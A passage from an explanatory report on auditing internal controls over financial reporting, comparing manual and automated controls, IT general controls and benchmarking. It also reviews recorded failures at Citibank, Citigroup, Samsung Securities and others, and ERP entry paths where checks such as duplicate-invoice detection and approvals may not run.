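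Manual and automated controls also fail in different patterns. A tired reviewer misses some bad invoices and catches others, while a wrong setting lets through every invoice of a certain kind, perhaps thousands, until somebody corrects it. A single test therefore reveals the fault if it covers the faulty condition. If it doesn't, losses can keep growing for as long as the setting stays wrong.

### What the single test depends on

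An auditor who tests the match in March learns how it works in March. The opinion on internal control refers to the last day of the financial year, and the PCAOB requires evidence that the controls have worked for a sufficient period before then. An auditor who also wants to rely on a control to reduce the checking of the accounts themselves needs evidence for the whole period of that reliance. For a manual control, this means sampling across the period. For an automated control, the auditor looks for evidence that nothing the result depends on has changed:

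- **The program.** A programmer may alter the code of the check.
- **Tables and parameters.** An administrator may raise a tolerance or clear a field. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest income correctly from a rate table, and is therefore only as good as the table.
- **Access.** The people who can change programs, settings and data may include some who shouldn't be able to.
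- **Master data.** Somebody may raise a customer's credit limit or change a supplier's bank account.

PCAOB's *AS 2110* lists most of these among the risks that auditors should understand. It also lists a less obvious one, the failure to make a necessary change. A credit check that has run unchanged for five years may be wrong because the company has since started selling through a subsidiary that the check does not cover.

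Many of the IT general controls that guard against these changes are manual. Typically, a manager approves each program change before a technician moves it into the live system. GAO suggests statistical sampling for such approvals, so the single test of the match depends partly on that sample. If a company made 400 changes in a year and five had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all five about 72% of the time. One of the five might have disabled the match, so it makes sense for the auditor to check the match's own change history as well.

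Once auditors have evaluated the design of an automated control and confirmed that the company uses it, the FRC allows them to test the general controls that keep it running consistently instead of testing its operation directly. The FRC doesn't allow this for manual controls, because evidence that an employee performed a review on one day is not evidence that they performed it on other days.

### Benchmarking: relying on last year's test

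An auditor may not need to repeat last year's test of an automated control. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking and allows it if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, when it was last tested.

The PCAOB considers this approach more suitable when the control belongs to an identifiable program, the application changes little, and a reliable report shows when programmers last compiled the program (turned its source code into the version that runs). It considers purchased software especially suitable if the supplier does not let customers see or alter the code.

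That reasoning is weaker for an ERP system, where customers can change the match tolerances without touching the code. SAP stores these tolerances in table T169G, so a program's compilation date doesn't show whether they have changed. De Bruijn and op het Veld explain that SAP does not record all table changes by default. An administrator has to switch on logging and choose the tables, and choosing too many can slow the system down. The log then records the old value, the new value and the date of each change.

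Without the log, the auditor can use SAP's transport records, which show when technicians moved changes into the live system. In one example, the last transport of the tolerance table was on 11 July 2006, so a baseline set later that year would still be valid. Transport records are weaker evidence than the log because they cover only transported changes, so an administrator who edits the table directly in the live system may leave no trace in them.

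In Toshkoff and Sacramone's three-year cycle, auditors test fully in the first year and only monitor the settings for changes in the next two. Comparing this December's tolerance with last December's will not reveal a change that an administrator made and reversed in between, like the one-hour increase described earlier. A log of every change will show both the change and its reversal, as long as that administrator cannot edit the log.

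Benchmarking can also take more work than it saves. De Bruijn and op het Veld point out that if one printed screen of settings is enough to test a control, repeating the test may take less work than proving that nothing has changed. Benchmarking is more useful for a complicated report or a custom-built calculation. Toshkoff and Sacramone would also avoid it in high-risk areas such as revenue.

Evidence that a control has not changed doesn't prove that it still works. The PCAOB gives the example of a control whose designer assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control stops being effective if staff begin to post negative amounts, or credits, to the account.

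Suppose a program holds a batch of supplier invoices for approval if the total exceeds $10,000. The rule works for years because every entry is an invoice. Then the company starts entering suppliers' credit notes in the same batches. A batch with a $15,000 invoice and a $6,000 credit note totals $9,000, so the program releases it without anyone approving the invoice. The program, the limit and the access rights have not changed since the auditor tested them.

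For this reason, the auditor must periodically set a new baseline. The PCAOB doesn't fix the interval, but it asks auditors to consider the strength of the general controls, any changes to the programs, the consequences of an error, and any business changes that affect the control. Both SAP guides treat three years as normal practice, but the auditor should not wait that long if the company changed what it enters into the system last month.

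### Reviews that rely on a system report

The treasury employee's review of the payment list is an IT-dependent manual control, so the auditor has to test both the review and the list. De Bruijn and op het Veld would sample the reviews every year. The auditor can benchmark the list separately.

The sampling formula treats each review as a separate chance of failure, but a faulty report affects all of them. If the report leaves out payments in foreign currencies, the employee can review it perfectly on all 25 sampled days, and the auditor will find no failures even though the control has never covered those payments.

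The FRC says an auditor can test a report by checking its inputs and outputs directly, or by testing the controls over how the system prepares it, including the general controls over changes to the report and its data. A direct check has to run in both directions. Tracing payments from a list back to invoices shows that the listed items are genuine. To check that the list is complete, the auditor has to start with the invoices that were due and look for them on the list.

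The person who runs the report can also make it incomplete by choosing the wrong subsidiary or date range, so the auditor needs to see which selections the employee used on the sampled days. If the employee copies the list into a spreadsheet before reviewing it, a deleted row or a wrong formula can introduce errors even when the system produced the list correctly. The FRC warns that controls over access and changes to spreadsheets are rarely as effective as general controls over larger systems.

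The FRC also gives an example in which an exception report is correct but the review is worthless, because the reviewer doesn't understand the report's purpose or takes no action on it. An auditor who collects only signed reports will not notice this. Asking what the reviewer did about a particular entry is a better test.

### Electronic evidence and the 2024 US amendments

Auditors increasingly analyze company data with their own software, and may match every invoice to a shipment instead of examining 25 invoices. In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on this kind of work, which apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) sets out the reasoning.

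One amendment proposed by the PCAOB covers information, such as a customer's order, that a company receives from outside and then gives to its auditor in electronic form. Evidence from outsiders normally carries more weight than the company's own records, but a company that stores an order in its system may be able to alter it before the auditor sees it. The amendment would require the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then to test either the handling or the controls over it.

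The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents US audit firms, objected that the PCAOB's proposed wording seemed to always require tests of IT general controls and application controls. It wanted auditors to be able to check the reliability of the information directly. The PCAOB adopted the paragraph largely as proposed.

Commenters also asked whether matching every transaction and finding no exceptions is enough evidence on its own. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer. In its example, an auditor who matches all invoiced quantities to shipped quantities in the company's data may still need to examine a sample of outside documents, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. Testing every item removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but it won't reveal a fake sale if the company invented matching invoice and shipping records.

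When such an analysis turns up odd items, the auditor must now determine whether they point to errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls. A full recalculation of the three-way match could therefore test both the payments and the control. The PCAOB allows one procedure to serve several purposes if it achieves the objective of each.

### Judgement and unusual transactions

Automated controls are not better for every purpose. According to the FRC, they may be more effective for large volumes of recurring transactions, predictable errors, and checks that can be fully specified. Matching ten thousand invoices meets all three conditions, but estimating the cost of a lawsuit meets none of them.

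The FRC notes that routine controls are less likely to cover significant matters that are unusual or depend on judgement. Management may respond to these in other ways, such as having senior managers or experts review the assumptions, or asking the board for approval. If the pump manufacturer receives notice of a major lawsuit, the FRC would have the auditor find out whether the company consulted its lawyers, whether anyone assessed the possible effect, and how it plans to disclose the lawsuit. An automated check could confirm that somebody had filled in the "estimated loss" field, but not that $2 million was a sensible figure.

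Manual controls are also useful for ordinary transactions with something odd about them, such as the overpriced bearings that pass the three-way match because the purchase order lists the same high price.

Manual controls can therefore require very different audit work. The daily payment review has 250 instances to sample from, whereas the company may estimate the cost of only one lawsuit in a year. For that estimate, the auditor has to examine the reviewers' reasoning, including the evidence they had and the questions they asked. The PCAOB treats complexity and significant judgement as factors that raise the risk associated with a control, so the auditor needs more evidence for the control over the lawsuit estimate, even though there are fewer instances to test.

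### When IT general controls fail

Suppose the auditor finds that three people in purchasing could change the match tolerances all year without approval. The test invoices in March all gave the right results, but they no longer show how the match worked in August.

GAO lets the auditor stop testing automated controls and system-dependent reviews if the general controls behind them are unlikely to be effective. The auditor then has to get more evidence from the transactions themselves, for example by comparing more payments with suppliers' invoices and delivery records. Some auditors test the general controls first so that they don't spend time testing checks they can't rely on.

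A weakness in general controls doesn't make the accounts wrong by itself, since someone still has to make a harmful change and the other controls have to miss its effects. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls the connection between the two a reliance chain and has the assessor follow it one link at a time:

1. Did the failure defeat the purpose of the general control, such as preventing unapproved changes to settings?
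2. If so, is there a reasonable possibility that an automated check or a report stopped working properly, without anyone noticing?
3. If so, is there a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, allowing for the other controls?

If the answer to every question is yes, the company has a material weakness. The Institute puts the burden of proof on anyone who concludes otherwise, because the company or its auditor had already identified the control as necessary. It also has the assessor consider related failures together. Weak approval of changes and weak password controls may each be tolerable, but together they may let somebody alter the match without being identified.

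In the example, the change log may settle the second question. If it shows that nobody changed the tolerances all year, and the three people couldn't edit the log, the match kept its March settings. If there is no log, the auditor can follow de Bruijn and op het Veld's suggestion and combine a check of the settings with audit software. The software can recalculate the match for every invoice of the year, provided that the stored orders and receipts are reliable.

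Other controls, such as a finance manager's monthly comparison of spending with the budget, can also reduce the severity of the weakness. The PCAOB counts such a control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. If a $2 million error would be material, a manager who investigates only differences above $5 million will not make up for a faulty match.

Checking more transactions may not be enough when a company processes everything electronically. If the system creates the order, records the receipt and pays the supplier without any paper, the auditor may have only records that the weak controls were supposed to protect. The FRC recognises that the auditor may then be unable to address the risk by testing transactions, and may have to consider the effect on the audit opinion.

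## Recorded failures of manual reviews, warnings and automated blocks

Published failures only partly test the auditors' ranking of automated controls above manual ones. Courts, regulators and newspapers record the errors that cost hundreds of millions or move a stock market, but not the single invoice that a reviewer missed or the thousands of invoices that a block correctly held. Most of the cases here come from banks and brokers, and they are better evidence of how each kind of control fails than of how often it fails.

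### Reviewers who share a mistake

In 2020 Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest. To do this in its loan software, staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Directing the principal there required entries in three fields, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only one.

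Under Citibank's "six-eyes" policy, a second person checked the entry and a third, more senior person approved it. Judge Jesse Furman found in his February 2021 trial judgment that all three believed filling in the one field was enough. Citibank sent out nearly $900 million, mostly its own money, and discovered the mistake the next day.

Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it, and the trial judge, Furman, ruled that they could keep it. The appeal court set that ruling aside in *Citibank v. Brigade* on 8 September 2022 but left the substance of his findings of fact unchanged. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

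A second or third review adds almost nothing if it shares the first one's error. Citibank's three employees were probably careful enough, but all three checked the same screen with the same wrong idea of what its fields did. A reviewer could have caught the error without understanding the fields by comparing the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due.

Furman viewed the policy more favorably. According to Banking Dive, he reasoned that an unprecedented mistake suggests a process that has generally worked. That reasoning is fair for errors of $900 million but weaker for small ones, because a $9,000 overpayment that the lender returns does not end up in a court judgment.

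The software had also shown the employee a soft warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm before continuing. The warning didn't include the amount, and some money was supposed to leave anyway, so it gave the employee little reason to stop.

Citibank's parent, Citigroup, had another failure of successive checks in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing a Financial Times report, reports that the error was missed by a payments employee and by a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, and that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no funds left the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account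 with $81 trillion* (2025).

The third employee caught the $81 trillion error by looking at balances that no longer made sense, where an error of that size is hard to overlook. The first two employees had been reviewing a transaction for approval. The third employee's check was a manual, detective control, the kind that auditors trust least, but it caught an error that two preventive reviews had missed.

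According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, Citigroup said that an $81 trillion payment would not have gone through in any case. That is plausible, because a limit that stops $81 trillion will never block a genuine payment. A limit that would have stopped the $900 million sent to Revlon's lenders is harder to set at a bank that routinely moves such sums. Lang (2025), in *Bank error in your favor*, reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of payments of that size.

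### Checking by eye and entering twice

Experiments can measure how often controls fail, which incidents alone don't show. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three ways of copying data from paper into a computer. One group entered the data once, another entered it once and then checked the screen against the paper by eye, and the third entered it twice and the computer pointed out any differences. Each student handled 30 sheets containing six types of data.

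The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who entered the data twice, and did not do significantly better than students who had not checked at all. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2020) later compared four methods, including reading the data aloud, and again found double entry the most accurate.

The experiment resembles an accounts payable clerk's job more than a manager's. The students were novices checking their own typing, and they faced no consequences for missing a digit. An experienced treasury employee who knows the suppliers would probably do better on an unusual payment, but may have only ten minutes to read 300 lines. The finding that carries over best is that people are poor at finding small differences between two long lists, while software is very good at it.

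Double entry combines manual and automated work, because people must make two entries before the computer can compare them. The three-way match works the same way. Double entry cannot find an error in the source document, because both entries will copy it. If Citibank had asked two employees to enter the Revlon payment separately, both might have filled in the same single field, and their entries would have matched.

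### 711 warnings and 58 cancelled orders

In the best-documented comparison of a soft warning with a hard block, both acted on the same mistake within minutes at Citigroup's London trading business. After investigating, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a combined £61.6 million in May 2024.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either a sum of money or a number of share index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

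The trader checked the value, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of them reported hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could choose to cancel everything or to override the soft warnings, and chose to override without reading to the end. A second window then asked for confirmation and gave the remaining total, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the basket:

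| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Went on after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system did not accept (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to keep selling | 42 | $24.6 billion |

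The hard blocks stopped every order they covered, but the soft warnings didn't stop any. By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million.

Some of the warnings were bad. The most important one, for any basket over $100 million, did trigger, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing market data, stated only that the value could not be found, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). A single alert reading "you are selling $444 billion" might have worked, although the trader accepted a confirmation window that gave a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

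Habit may explain part of this. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar window and later indicated that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether staff in the region had good reasons to override soft warnings. The two incidents fit the pattern of the duplicate-invoice alarms, which reviewers learn to release, but they don't show how often traders read the warnings they dismiss.

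Staff were also supposed to monitor the trades in real time. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none. A separate monitoring team's filter removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader found the mistake while checking a risk report to see whether a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly.

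### Limits that nobody had set, or had set too high

The hard blocks that held on 2 May were too loose. One cancelled any single order above $2 billion, but the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion. Three days later the firm cut the limit to $250 million.

The more serious gap was that London had no block on the value of a whole basket. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it cancelled any basket above $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident, and the firm added one in London on 13 May. An auditor who tested this control in New York and assumed that London used the same settings would have reported a block that London did not have.

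Staff also change control settings without approval, or don't review the changes later. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile, staff raised the price move that would suspend sales of a share from 5% to 15%. This was sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for two years. With the old threshold, the firm would have sold less on 2 May. Elsewhere in the business, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on electronic price quotes between January 2020 and February 2021 without knowing that they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases.

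Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, lacked a more basic block. On 6 April 2018 it was due to pay employees who held its shares a dividend of 1,000 won (about $1) per share. An employee selected shares instead of won, and the system credited 1,000 new shares for each one held. That created 2,812,950,000 shares on paper, worth 111.9 trillion won at the previous day's price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*. DW reports that the new shares were more than 30 times the company's outstanding shares.

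Like the London trader, the employee had entered a correct number in the wrong unit. Neither a format check nor a look-up would catch this, because 1,000 is a valid number of shares. A limit would have caught it, because a company cannot distribute thirty times its own share capital as a staff dividend.

The firm took 37 minutes to stop trading in the new shares after it recognised the error, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018). In the meantime, 16 employees sold 5.01 million of the shares, although the firm had told staff about the mistake, The Korea Times (2018) reports. The firm's share price fell by almost 12% during the day. South Korea's Supreme Court has since ordered the firm to pay the National Pension Service about 1.86 billion won, half of the assessed damages, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities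 firm liable for investor losses*.

The FSC required brokers to handle cash and share dividends in separate systems and to cap the value of shares in any one deposit that involves manual work, for example at 6 billion won. The separation is probably the better remedy, because a cap applied to each employee's account instead of the whole dividend would still have let small holders' deposits through, much as split purchase orders pass an approval limit. At the 2018 share price, an employee who owned 150 shares would have received 150,000 new ones worth just under 6 billion won.

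Brokers' rules did not cover every firm that holds customers' assets. In early 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb mistakenly distributed 620,000 bitcoins, about 3% of all the bitcoins that can ever exist. It later reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*). The inspections that followed found that three exchanges compared their records with their actual holdings only once a day, and the Financial Services Commission plans to make all of them do it automatically every five minutes (채동수, 2026, *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*). This detective control would shorten the time in which somebody can sell assets that don't exist, but would not prevent the mistaken credit.

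### One fault, a million orders

Each of these errors began with one person and one entry. A single software fault can cause many errors, and this also happened at the London business.

1. In January 2021 the business asked its technology staff to switch off some risk checks in the program that routes orders to exchanges, because another system already performed the same checks earlier.
2. The technology staff switched them off. A software bug meant that this also disabled other controls, including the one that stops the program from sending duplicate orders.
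3. Nothing happened for about four months.
4. In May 2021 a client sent an order for one share. The program began generating orders for it at about 600 a second.
5. At 14:27 the exchange noticed. By 14:45, when a support team cancelled the original order, the program had generated 1,066,493 orders.

At 600 a second, sending that many orders takes about half an hour. A clerk who forgot to check for duplicates might have sent two or three. The staff monitoring the program noticed nothing because the bug had disabled the control that sent the alerts.

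This case raises a problem for the auditors' ranking. A test of the duplicate check in December 2020 would presumably have shown it working, and the request in January concerned different checks. An auditor looking for changes to the duplicate check might therefore have found none and relied on the December result. To find the fault, the auditor would have needed a fresh test or a log of whether the check was still running. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

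An automated program can also repeat a person's mistake. In 2013 an input error in an automated options-trading program cost Hanmaek Investment & Securities, another South Korean broker, about 46.2 billion won, and the firm went bankrupt.

The record mostly fits the usual view that people make errors case by case, while software repeats an error in every case the fault covers. The Revlon payment is a partial exception, since three people made one error together, and anyone else at the bank with the same belief would have repeated it on the next such payment. Reviewers with the same training and the same wrong instructions can fail as uniformly as a program.

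A hard block can also work as intended and still lead to a loss when staff hurry to fix the rejected transaction by hand. In May 2018 a client asked the London business to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got the first part, for 2 million shares, to the exchange before the close. They noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The purchase pushed up the closing price with no sale to offset it, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

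### Whether companies with ERP systems report fewer weaknesses

*The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems on the Effectiveness of Internal Controls over Financial Reporting* (Morris, 2011) found that US companies that introduced ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 were less likely to report control weaknesses under section 404 than matched companies without such systems. This was true of both company-wide controls and controls over particular accounts. The result is what we would expect if automated controls are more reliable than manual ones.

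Chen, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Information Technology Capability, Internal Control Effectiveness, and Audit Fees and Delays*, also found fewer material weaknesses at companies with stronger information technology in general. General IT strength is a broader measure than owning an ERP system and is even harder to separate from good management.

These companies were not assigned their software at random. A company that can afford an ERP project and finish it probably also has a larger finance department and better-paid accountants, and matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Companies also tend to redesign their purchasing and accounting procedures when they install the software, as Ford did when it stopped using invoices, so some of the benefit may come from the new procedures. Section 404 reports began in 2004, after every company in the Morris sample had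 introduced its system, so they miss most of the difficult first months.

The studies count only weaknesses that companies reported, so they miss any that nobody found. Sampling manual reviews tends to turn up the odd missing signature, while a gap in an automated check can go unnoticed for years, as London's missing basket limit did. ERP companies might therefore report fewer weaknesses partly because theirs are harder to find. The results still favour automated controls, but the size of the difference is probably not a good estimate of how much more reliable they are.

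Few results for individual controls become public, though they would be more informative than results for whole companies. In November 2020, 18 months before the mistaken basket, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 31 controls on the London trading desk, 28 manual and three automated, and judged 61% of them effective. The PRA's account does not give separate rates for manual and automated controls, and three automated controls would be too few for a comparison anyway.

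## Which checks run when a transaction does not come through the screen

A check that stops a clerk from entering an invoice on a screen does not necessarily run when the invoice reaches the ERP system by another entry path. The pump-seal supplier's invoice can also arrive in an uploaded file, or another program can send it through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. A scheduled job can also create it with nobody present. Citigroup had a similar gap between offices, where its New York desk had a block on very large baskets of shares that its London desk lacked.

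### Where the software enforces a rule

Software can enforce a rule at four points:

- **The screen.** The entry form checks a value when the user types it. Programs that don't use the form never meet the rule.
- **The application program.** The program that posts the invoice runs the check, such as the three-way match. Other programs meet the rule only if they use the same code.
- **The workflow.** The system sends the document to an approver and should wait for an answer.
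- **The database.** The software that stores the records refuses any record that breaks the rule, whichever program sends it.

A rule usually covers more paths the closer it sits to the stored data. Look-ups would fit well in the database, which already holds the list of valid suppliers, but SAP's training lesson *Defining Relationships Between Database Tables* explains that the rule tying a field to its list of valid values stays in the application layer. On SAP's older screens, this rule produced an automatic input check. In modern SAP programming it mainly serves as documentation, so a programmer who writes a new route into the table has to add the check.

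Microsoft's Dynamics 365 attaches many rules to its tables. According to Microsoft's *Validations, default values, and unmapped fields*, these rules run whenever a program inserts, changes or deletes a record, whichever path it uses. If any field fails its check, the system stops before checking the record as a whole. But a programmer can switch the check off for one field or a whole table, and that applies to every program that sends data by that route.

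Microsoft confirms that its Dynamics 365 applications on Power Platform, by contrast, accept records imported from Excel even when mandatory fields are blank. This is by design, and a customer who wants the fields filled has to write an extra check.

### A second copy of INV-1001 on each path

Suppose the pump manufacturer has already recorded invoice INV-1001 for $19,000, and a second copy arrives with every field the same. The company has ticked the duplicate box on the supplier's record, so SAP's matching rule ought to catch the copy. Whether it does depends on the path:

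| How the copy arrives | When SAP checks for a duplicate | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk types it | When the online messages are on | Set them to "error" |
| A clerk uploads a file | When the background messages are on | Set those to "error" as well |
| A program sends it to invoice verification | When the background messages are on and the software includes SAP's correction | Install the correction if it is missing, and set the messages |
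| A program posts it straight to the accounts | Never | Build the check into the sending program |
| A scheduled job creates it | When the background messages are on | Set the messages and tell the supplier not to bill |
| A scripted robot types it | As for the clerk | Use "error", because a script can dismiss a warning |

SAP has one pair of duplicate messages for online entries and another for background entries, and it tells companies that want both covered to configure all four. A company that configures only the online pair has a hard block on duplicates entered on the screen but no block on uploaded ones. SAP advised the customer whose invoice had come in a second time through Ariba to set all four, then repeat the sequence and confirm that the second posting fails.

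A user may be able to get around a failed upload. If SAP flags an uploaded invoice as a duplicate, the user can open it from the upload list and post it by hand. In the case SAP describes, the user sees only a warning when doing so.

Programs can send supplier invoices to SAP's invoice verification, which runs the three-way match, or post them straight to the accounts. SAP's *BAPI/EDI/API* says that invoice verification lacks a duplicate check for automatic invoices in both the older and the current product. (A BAPI is SAP's older form of API, and EDI is the exchange of standard electronic documents between companies.) SAP has since issued a correction that makes the check available for these invoices, but customers still have to switch on its messages.

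SAP has no such fix for its accounting interface. SAP's *No Duplicate Invoice Check for API Posting*, about the cloud product, explains that the check is meant to stop people from accidentally entering an invoice twice and that SAP did not design it for automatic postings. SAP recommends that the sending program search the existing invoices before it posts a new one. Whoever writes each sending program is therefore responsible for building in the check, and an auditor who reads only SAP's settings can't tell whether they did. An invoice that enters this way also misses the three-way match.

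Customers have known about this since at least 2009, when one who had built an invoice form on the accounting interface asked on SAP's forum why the form accepted duplicate invoices that SAP's own screen rejected (Yarlagadda, 2009).

If a company sets an invoice message to "warning", a program that uses the older interface does not receive it, according to SAP's *BAPI warning and information messages*. A clerk on the screen sees the warning and can stop, but the program's invoice posts without it. Errors can still block an invoice on this interface. SAP's *Error message M8_2 816 "Duplicate material entries are not allowed"* describes a rejection when an invoice lists the same goods twice.

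A scheduled job can create an invoice from the goods receipt, much as Ford paid its suppliers on receipt. The supplier has not sent an invoice yet, so the entry lacks the supplier's invoice number. If the supplier bills anyway and a clerk types INV-1001, the two references will probably differ and the duplicate check will miss the second invoice. The three-way match should still block payment of that invoice, because the first one has already used up the delivered quantity.

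### A custom check that ran only for people

Companies can write their own checks and attach them at points that SAP provides. One customer's check on sales orders worked when staff typed an order but not when another program sent one through the API.

SAP says one possible cause is that the custom code first looks up the customer's record, which the API's account has no permission to read. The code then finds nothing and skips the rest. Staff have the permission through another role. SAP recommends giving the API's account a set of permissions that includes the record.

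Security staff normally give a program as few permissions as possible, but here a missing permission switched off a control without producing an error message. A safer design would reject the order whenever the check cannot read the data it needs. The quickest way to find this fault is to send the API an order that should be rejected and see whether it is.

### Approvals that users can skip

An invoice for $30,000 of legal advice has no purchase order to match, so the manager's approval may be the main control on it. In SAP's cloud product, the clerk who enters it can press "Save as Completed", which stores the invoice without posting it and starts the approval workflow, or "Post", which records it in the accounts immediately without starting the workflow. SAP's *Supplier Invoice "Post" button still available in "Supplier Invoices List" application* confirms that no standard setting hides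 or disables the "Post" button.

While the manager's approval is pending in the workflow, anyone with the right to post supplier invoices can still open the parked invoice and post it. The system then marks the approval "Cancelled", according to SAP's *Parked supplier invoice posted manually while Flexible Workflow is active*. SAP designed it this way so that authorised staff can post urgent invoices without waiting.

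SAP offers two remedies:

1. Take the right to post away from the staff who enter invoices and leave them only the right to save.
2. Write a custom check that rejects any attempt to post while an approval is pending.

Removing the right is the simpler and probably more reliable remedy, since it doesn't depend on custom code that may behave differently on another path. A company that needs the urgent route can leave the right with a few people and review the invoices whose approval shows "Cancelled" every month. The reviewer has to look separately for invoices that someone posted directly, which aren't on that list because they never had an approval to cancel.

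Payment blocks have a similar weakness. SAP's *Cannot restrict "Unblock for Payment" while allowing "Block for Payment"* describes a customer that wanted accounts payable staff to be able to block a supplier's invoice but not unblock it. The permission it tried to restrict governs both actions, so staff who could block an invoice could also unblock one that the three-way match had blocked, without going through the release procedure. The customer regarded this as a gap in its Sarbanes-Oxley controls.

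Microsoft's *Restrict and allow usage of a record* explains that a workflow in Business Central, the company's ERP system for smaller businesses, can stop staff from posting a record, exporting it as a payment or printing it as a cheque until the approver agrees. Staff can still edit journal lines after they have asked for approval, but Microsoft states that an error then stops them from posting the lines. In SAP's standard design, by contrast, approval is only a request to the approver, and anyone with the right permission can post without waiting for the answer.

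### Switches on a single request or import

In NetSuite, Oracle's ERP system for small and medium-sized companies, the sender of a transaction can change which checks apply to it. Oracle's *Request-Level Preferences* lists settings that a program can include in a request to one of NetSuite's APIs to override the company's own. A request can switch off the company's scripts and workflows, treat mandatory custom fields as optional, or stop NetSuite from recording changes to custom fields in its audit notes.

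By default, NetSuite runs scripts and workflows for API requests, as Oracle's *Company-Wide Preferences* explains. A user needs a special permission to control them, and NetSuite rejects a request that tries to do so without it. Switching them off has a legitimate use, since a company that loads ten years of old invoices doesn't want to send each one for approval again.

The same page describes a remedy for lost warnings. A company can have NetSuite treat every warning as an error and reject the request, so that a program that would have ignored the warning, or a person, has to deal with it. But NetSuite then also rejects transactions that a clerk would have looked at and rightly let through.

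File uploads to NetSuite have their own tick-box that controls whether scripts and workflows run. Administrators can stop chosen roles from changing it, and Oracle's *Server Scripting and Workflow Execution* warns that turning scripts and workflows off can corrupt data. NetSuite saves the setting with the import. If an employee clears the box to load old invoices and saves the import, the next person to use that import will probably upload this month's invoices with both off.

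Supplier bank accounts are the most tempting target for this kind of gap, because a fraudster who changes one doesn't need to touch an invoice. Dynamics 365 can require approval when an employee changes a bank account in the browser. A separate setting governs changes that arrive by import, and Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow* gives three options:

- **Allow changes without approval.** The import overwrites the account number.
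- **Reject changes.** The import fails if it touches a protected field.
- **Create change proposals.** The system keeps the old number and stores the new one as a proposal, which someone must then submit for approval.

A company can therefore require a manager's approval for each change made on the screen, yet accept a spreadsheet of 300 new account numbers without approval. An auditor who tests the control in the browser will see it work. The approval rule for new bank accounts, however, uses one setting for both the screen and the import.

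### Technical users and the log

When a clerk types an invoice, the ERP system checks the clerk's permissions and records the clerk's name. When another program enters the invoice, it usually signs in with a technical user, a system account that belongs to the program rather than to a person. The ERP system then checks that account's permissions and records its name. The person using the other program may have far fewer rights in the ERP system than the technical user, or none.

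A shared technical account can defeat segregation of duties without breaking any rule in the ERP system. Suppose a purchasing portal uses one technical account to create suppliers, enter invoices and release payment blocks, so the account needs all three rights. An employee who can use all three functions in the portal can then perform duties the company meant to separate, and the ERP system's permission checks will pass at each step because the account has the required right. A report on conflicting permissions among employees won't list that employee. The company has to divide the duties in the portal, or give the portal three accounts and control which portal users can reach each one.

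The log has the same limitation. If 40 people use the portal, the ERP system records all their work under one name. An investigator can still find out who entered an invoice if the portal keeps its own log and passes on a transaction number that links the two logs. Passing on each person's identity is better, because the ERP system can then check that person's rights and record their name.

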